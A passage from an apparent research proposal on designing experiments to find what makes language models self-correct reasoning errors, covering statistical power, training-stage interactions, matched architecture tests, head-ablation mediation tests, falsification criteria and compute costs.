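| 3 | 50,000 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 500 | 2.2 |

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the comparison's uncertainty, but using a hundred times as many test errors barely reduces it. With three runs per group, the standard error cannot fall below 4.1 points, however many test errors are used.

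To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many runs:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

Verma calculates that detecting a difference of 5 points requires about 16 runs per group, 3 points about 44, and 2 points about 99. With three runs per group, a comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

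The factorial design does better because each run contributes to several comparisons. Each of the two RL recipes would have 36 runs, enough to detect an average difference of about 3.3 points. The effect of pretraining data is harder to test because the 72 models would come from only 18 pretraining runs, nine with each kind of data. If most of the variation arises in pretraining, the smallest detectable difference would be about 6.6 points.

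These numbers depend on σ, which nobody has measured for repair rates across a whole pipeline. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the variation from sampling test problems. Other estimates are smaller. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the average accuracy of GRPO models on six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points over three seeds. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports 1.0 point for an agent trained with RL, but every run started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so this figure excludes variation from earlier stages. Researchers should measure σ in a pilot at the smallest size before committing to the larger models.

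Using the same seeds for both recipes can also help. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, a new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three paired seeds at 1.5 billion parameters. These differences varied less than the scores did.

### When RL helps only a prepared model

The effect of one training stage may depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction. In the invented repair rates below, RL helps only if pretraining has prepared the model.

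| Pretraining data | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo solutions | 10% | 11% | 1 point |
| Solutions with corrections | 15% | 45% | 30 points |

RL adds 1 point to the first model's score and 30 to the second's, so two laboratories that each tested only one of the models would reach opposite conclusions about whether RL teaches self-correction. The average gain of 15.5 points is far from both results. The interaction is the difference between the gains, 30 − 1 = 29 points. Because most of the improvement required both pretraining and RL, there is no single way to divide the final 45% between them.

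Figures from Akter and colleagues show why the score before RL matters. On the four mathematics benchmarks used at both stages, the averages imply that the model pretrained without reasoning data rose from 42.8 to 46.0 during RL, while the model pretrained with it rose from 64.7 to 64.8. The gap therefore shrank from 21.9 to 18.8 points, although Akter and colleagues report that the advantage from pretraining on reasoning data continued to widen during RL. Pretraining on this data had a large effect on the final score, but it did not make RL more effective in mathematics. The result comes from one pair of models after a single pass through the RL data, so it does not rule out an interaction elsewhere.

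Interactions also take more data to detect than average effects. Estimating an interaction between pretraining data and RL recipe would mean comparing four groups of 18 models. With σ at 5 points, the interaction would have to reach about 6.6 points for the 72-run experiment to detect it reliably, even if every run were independent.

### A matched test of architecture

Architecture can be tested in the same way, by training two designs on identical data. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Olmo Hybrid*, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. In Olmo 3, 75% of the layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. They replaced those layers with ones that compress the earlier text, and otherwise largely followed the Olmo 3 recipe. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens.

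Their results on retrieving information from long texts are relevant to whether compression makes earlier numbers harder to check. With the same method of extending the context, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on texts of about 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8) but higher at 64,000 tokens (76.9 against 70.9). Compression therefore need not make distant text harder to use, at least compared with layers limited to a recent window of text.

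The match is not exact. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters instead of 6.8 billion and fewer attention heads, and it was mid-trained on the data for the larger Olmo 3 model at twice the batch size. The difference in mid-training matters most here because "wait" entered Olmo 3 at that stage. An older pair from Nvidia is less closely matched. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) notes that those models also differ in how they represent position, normalise internal states and process each token.

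Researchers could run a cleaner test by adding a hybrid version at 400 million parameters and pretraining it on each kind of data with three seeds. This would take six more pretraining runs. They should match the data exactly and report both parameters and computation per token.

### Disabling a suspected component

If training on corrections improves repair, a mediation test can show whether the improvement depends on a particular part of the network. The researchers would disable the same component, such as a group of attention heads, in models trained on corrections and on placebos. They would then calculate:

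Share dependent on the component = 1 − (difference with it disabled) / (difference with it intact)

Suppose the models trained on corrections repair 50% of errors and the others 20%. Disabling the heads lowers the rates to 24% and 18%. The difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 6, so 80% of the training effect depends on those heads in this test.

To rule out general damage, the researchers should disable equally large random groups of heads for comparison and check that the models still solve error-free steps. They must also report false alarms, since a model that rejects everything, like Lee and colleagues' Countdown model without its checking heads, would appear good at catching errors in a test with only wrong answers. The researchers should choose the heads using one set of errors and seeds and test them on another, because some heads may seem important in the first set only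 by chance.

The reverse test would copy the heads' activity from a model trained on corrections into a placebo model. If repair improves, the activity can contribute to repair as well as being necessary for it. The test works only if the two networks represent information similarly, which is more likely when they started from the same initial weights.

### Results that would count against each hypothesis

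The experiment is useful only if its possible results could contradict the main explanations.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| RL needs corrections in the pretraining data | After RL, models pretrained on placebos repair natural errors just as often, even without corrective fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on corrections teaches repair | It improves only the repair of injected errors, or helps no more than placebo fine-tuning |
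| RL works by penalising wrong decisions | The recipe that ignores wrong solutions improves repair just as much |
| Greater size produces self-correction by itself | Without corrections in either dataset, repair of the shared errors does not improve with size |
| Hybrid layers improve self-correction | Matched hybrid and ordinary models repair errors equally often |
| A particular group of heads carries the effect | Disabling it reduces the training effect no more than disabling random heads |

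To test confidence training, researchers could also train some of the fine-tuned models to estimate whether each step is correct, and train others for as long on shuffled labels. If the first group distinguished errors from correct steps better but corrected no more errors, better monitoring alone would not be enough to improve correction.

To reject a hypothesis, an experiment would have to find no significant difference and produce a confidence interval that excludes any effect large enough to matter. Some results would have narrow implications. For example, even if the two RL recipes performed equally well, penalties might still help on problems where correct solutions are very rare.

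### What researchers could afford

Pretraining takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If every model in the 72-run experiment were pretrained on 20 billion tokens, the 18 pretraining runs would need about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. The four models that Akter and colleagues trained on 512 H100 processors needed about 1.9 × 10²³, more than 100 times as many. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, one processor would complete the 18 runs in about 1,050 hours.

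RL would probably take more GPU time because generating text uses processors less efficiently. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 RL steps took about 160 H200 hours for a 50-million-parameter chess model. Even at that rate, 72 runs would take 11,520 H200 hours, and most of the proposed models are much larger. Researchers could start with the 24 runs at the smallest size.

Several parts of these experiments would take less computation with open models. Merrill and colleagues have released Olmo Hybrid, so comparing its error repair with Olmo 3's requires no training. Researchers could also start from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 checkpoint saved before mid-training. This checkpoint almost never writes "wait". Training six copies of it on 10 billion tokens each, three with corrections and three with placebos, would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations in total. That is more computation than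 the synthetic pretraining runs need, but it uses a model that has been trained on ordinary text. Because all six copies would share the same original pretraining, using different seeds would not show how much the results vary between pretraining runs.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) explores transferring beliefs between checkpoints as a possible shortcut, and compares the resulting models with models trained on those beliefs directly. Researchers would have to show that this method can also transfer a procedure, such as detecting and repairing an error, before using it here.
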